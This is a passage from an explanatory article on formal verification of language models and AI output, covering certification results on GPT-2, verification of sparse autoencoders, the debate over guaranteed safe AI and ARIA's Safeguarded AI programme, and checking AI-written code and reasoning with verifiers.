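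Another approach is to replace the Transformer with something simpler. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a recurrent network with running totals can compute the attention of a decoder-only Transformer, the type behind most chatbots. It then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with numbers on its transitions, and tests the automaton against a reference. The guarantees are for a restricted Transformer architecture and, as with the automata extracted from recurrent networks, depend on how closely the automaton matches the original.

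### Results on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues apply their method to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and report the first verification from input to output at that size. They approximate the whole stack of blocks near the input by one linear map and add a remainder for the error, which avoids sets that grow with every block. They have a proven bound on this remainder, but in practice they use a tighter estimate from samples, which they double for GPT-2. Random search and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on two models, but samples can miss the largest error, so results that rely on the estimate are not strict proofs. The results about attention in the first layer don't need the estimate.

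The regions are also tiny. Every embedding value may change by 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The original sentence is therefore the only real text in such a region, so a certificate does not cover even one replaced word.

The method is more informative about the model's internal parts. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under changes of up to 0.0005, one head's most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 test sentences. They could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, verification took about 45 minutes per sample. The method certified 41.1% of the queries on that model, while attacks failed to refute 90.9%.

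Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow larger and more meaningful changes but verify one layer at a time. For each word, they form the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. This avoids listing every combination of synonyms, which would mean about 60 million sentences for ten words with five synonyms each.

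Ladner and Althoff verify the tools that researchers use to interpret a language model, rather than the model's answers. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features, which people can then label. Ladner and Althoff subtract its output from the values it should reconstruct and use a verifier to bound the difference. For GPT-2, they found substantial errors at every layer, with larger errors in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with a loss based on reachable sets cut the proved error bound by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features, only two or three provably stayed among the top 20 when synonyms replaced the original words.

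These guarantees start in the middle of the model. Sound bounds computed from the model's input would be too loose, so Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input set from the values that sampled sentences produce there. They hope to connect the layers as CoVeNN connects parts of a network, by showing that each block's outputs fit inside the next block's input box. At layer 6, their boxes are still about five times too small.

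They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. GPT-2 is not robust in those cases, so no verifier could prove that it is. It is not clear that it should be, since "a big" and "a large" can reasonably have different continuations, and a larger verifier would not determine which changes count as errors.

| Work | Largest model | What the result covers |
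|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | About 4,000 parameters | A classifier that receives finished sentence embeddings |
| Zhang and colleagues | 355 million | Very small changes to embeddings, partly with sampled estimates |
| Ladner and Althoff | 1–2 billion | Interpretation tools for single layers |

Deployed models are much larger. The open model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. It also processes far longer texts than the sentences in these experiments, and each extra token adds terms to the softmax.

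### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Despite this gap, some researchers want formal guarantees for the most advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that such systems should run only with a proof that they meet human requirements. An AI could find the proof itself, and a small checker could confirm it. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

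- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

In the proof about one car following another, the equations of motion are the world model, "no crash" is the specification, and the verifier combines a theorem prover with a neural network verifier. Researchers disagree about how far this pattern extends.

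Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the world. To prove that an AI will not help create a dangerous virus, for example, someone would need a model of how molecules act in the human body and measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson argues that neither will be accurate enough, and that AI is unlikely to supply them in time. The shunting-yard experiment gives the objection some support, since a valid proof about the steering did not keep the train out of danger.

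Defenders reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for everything that could happen. Suppose a car's brakes slow it by somewhere between 5 and 8 metres per second squared. A proof that assumes 5 is valid for the whole range, but it makes the car more cautious. At 20 metres per second, the car must keep 40 metres free instead of the 25 it would need if its brakes always achieved 8. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees* (2025) proposes a reachability analysis that does not rely on a robot model, since such a model may not match the real dynamics. Developers can also limit what the AI can do, which leaves less of the world to model.

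These replies are convincing where someone can bound what might happen, as with brakes, voltages or drug doses. Nobody knows a comparable bound for how people react to a persuasive text or what an unfamiliar molecule does in the body. Dickson's objection therefore still holds for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, though favorable to the approach, suggests that "guarantee" is the wrong word and treats formal methods as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

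The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One part of it develops languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second would have given one team at least £10 million to build specialised AI that uses them. The newsletter reports that ARIA cancelled the second part in 2025, shortly before it was due to start, and had no open funding call that autumn. ARIA said it now expected general AI models to gain the necessary skills anyway, and would broaden the toolkit instead.

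The long machine-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 support that expectation for the verifier. They are much weaker evidence about the other two components, because a mathematical theorem already has a precise statement and needs no model of the physical world.

### Checking the output instead of the weights

For some tasks, it is enough to verify the AI's output instead of the AI itself. If the AI writes a program, a verifier can check that program regardless of the network's size. Newcomb and Ochoa excluded studies of this approach from their review, so the earlier counts of methods do not include them.

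Logical Intelligence's *Automatic Formal Verification for Code Generation* distinguishes three ways to divide the work between people and AI. People can write the specification and the code and leave the proof to the AI, or they can write only the specification and leave the rest to the AI. They can also describe what they want in ordinary language and let the AI write everything, but then the proof guarantees little unless someone reads the specification. Collins Aerospace (2026) recommends having language models produce artefacts that engineers can inspect and verify, such as architecture models, specifications for data parsers and code in memory-safe languages.

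A failed check can also guide the next attempt. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) study loops in which a language model and a verifier take turns. If there are four stages and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, a stage takes at most 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process at most 4/δ. For δ = 0.2, the bound is 20 attempts. The calculation assumes that success is always possible. If the code cannot meet its specification, the loop runs forever unless a separate limit stops it.

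Solvers can also check some reasoning written in ordinary language. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), the SMT solver Z3 looks for a case in which a step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. If it finds one, the step is invalid, even if the final answer is right. The language model GPT-5.5 reviewed 2,000 steps written by a smaller model and judged 778 of them invalid. It agreed with the solvers on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps for which both gave a clear answer. The paper also uses the results to reward a model during training for valid steps, not just correct answers.

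The specification problem returns in a milder form. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, a program could sort the list correctly and send a copy to a stranger, unless the specification also limits what else the program may do. Such conditions can be written for code, and often for a robot's planned route, but for medical advice or a news summary they are as hard to write as the definition of a pedestrian.
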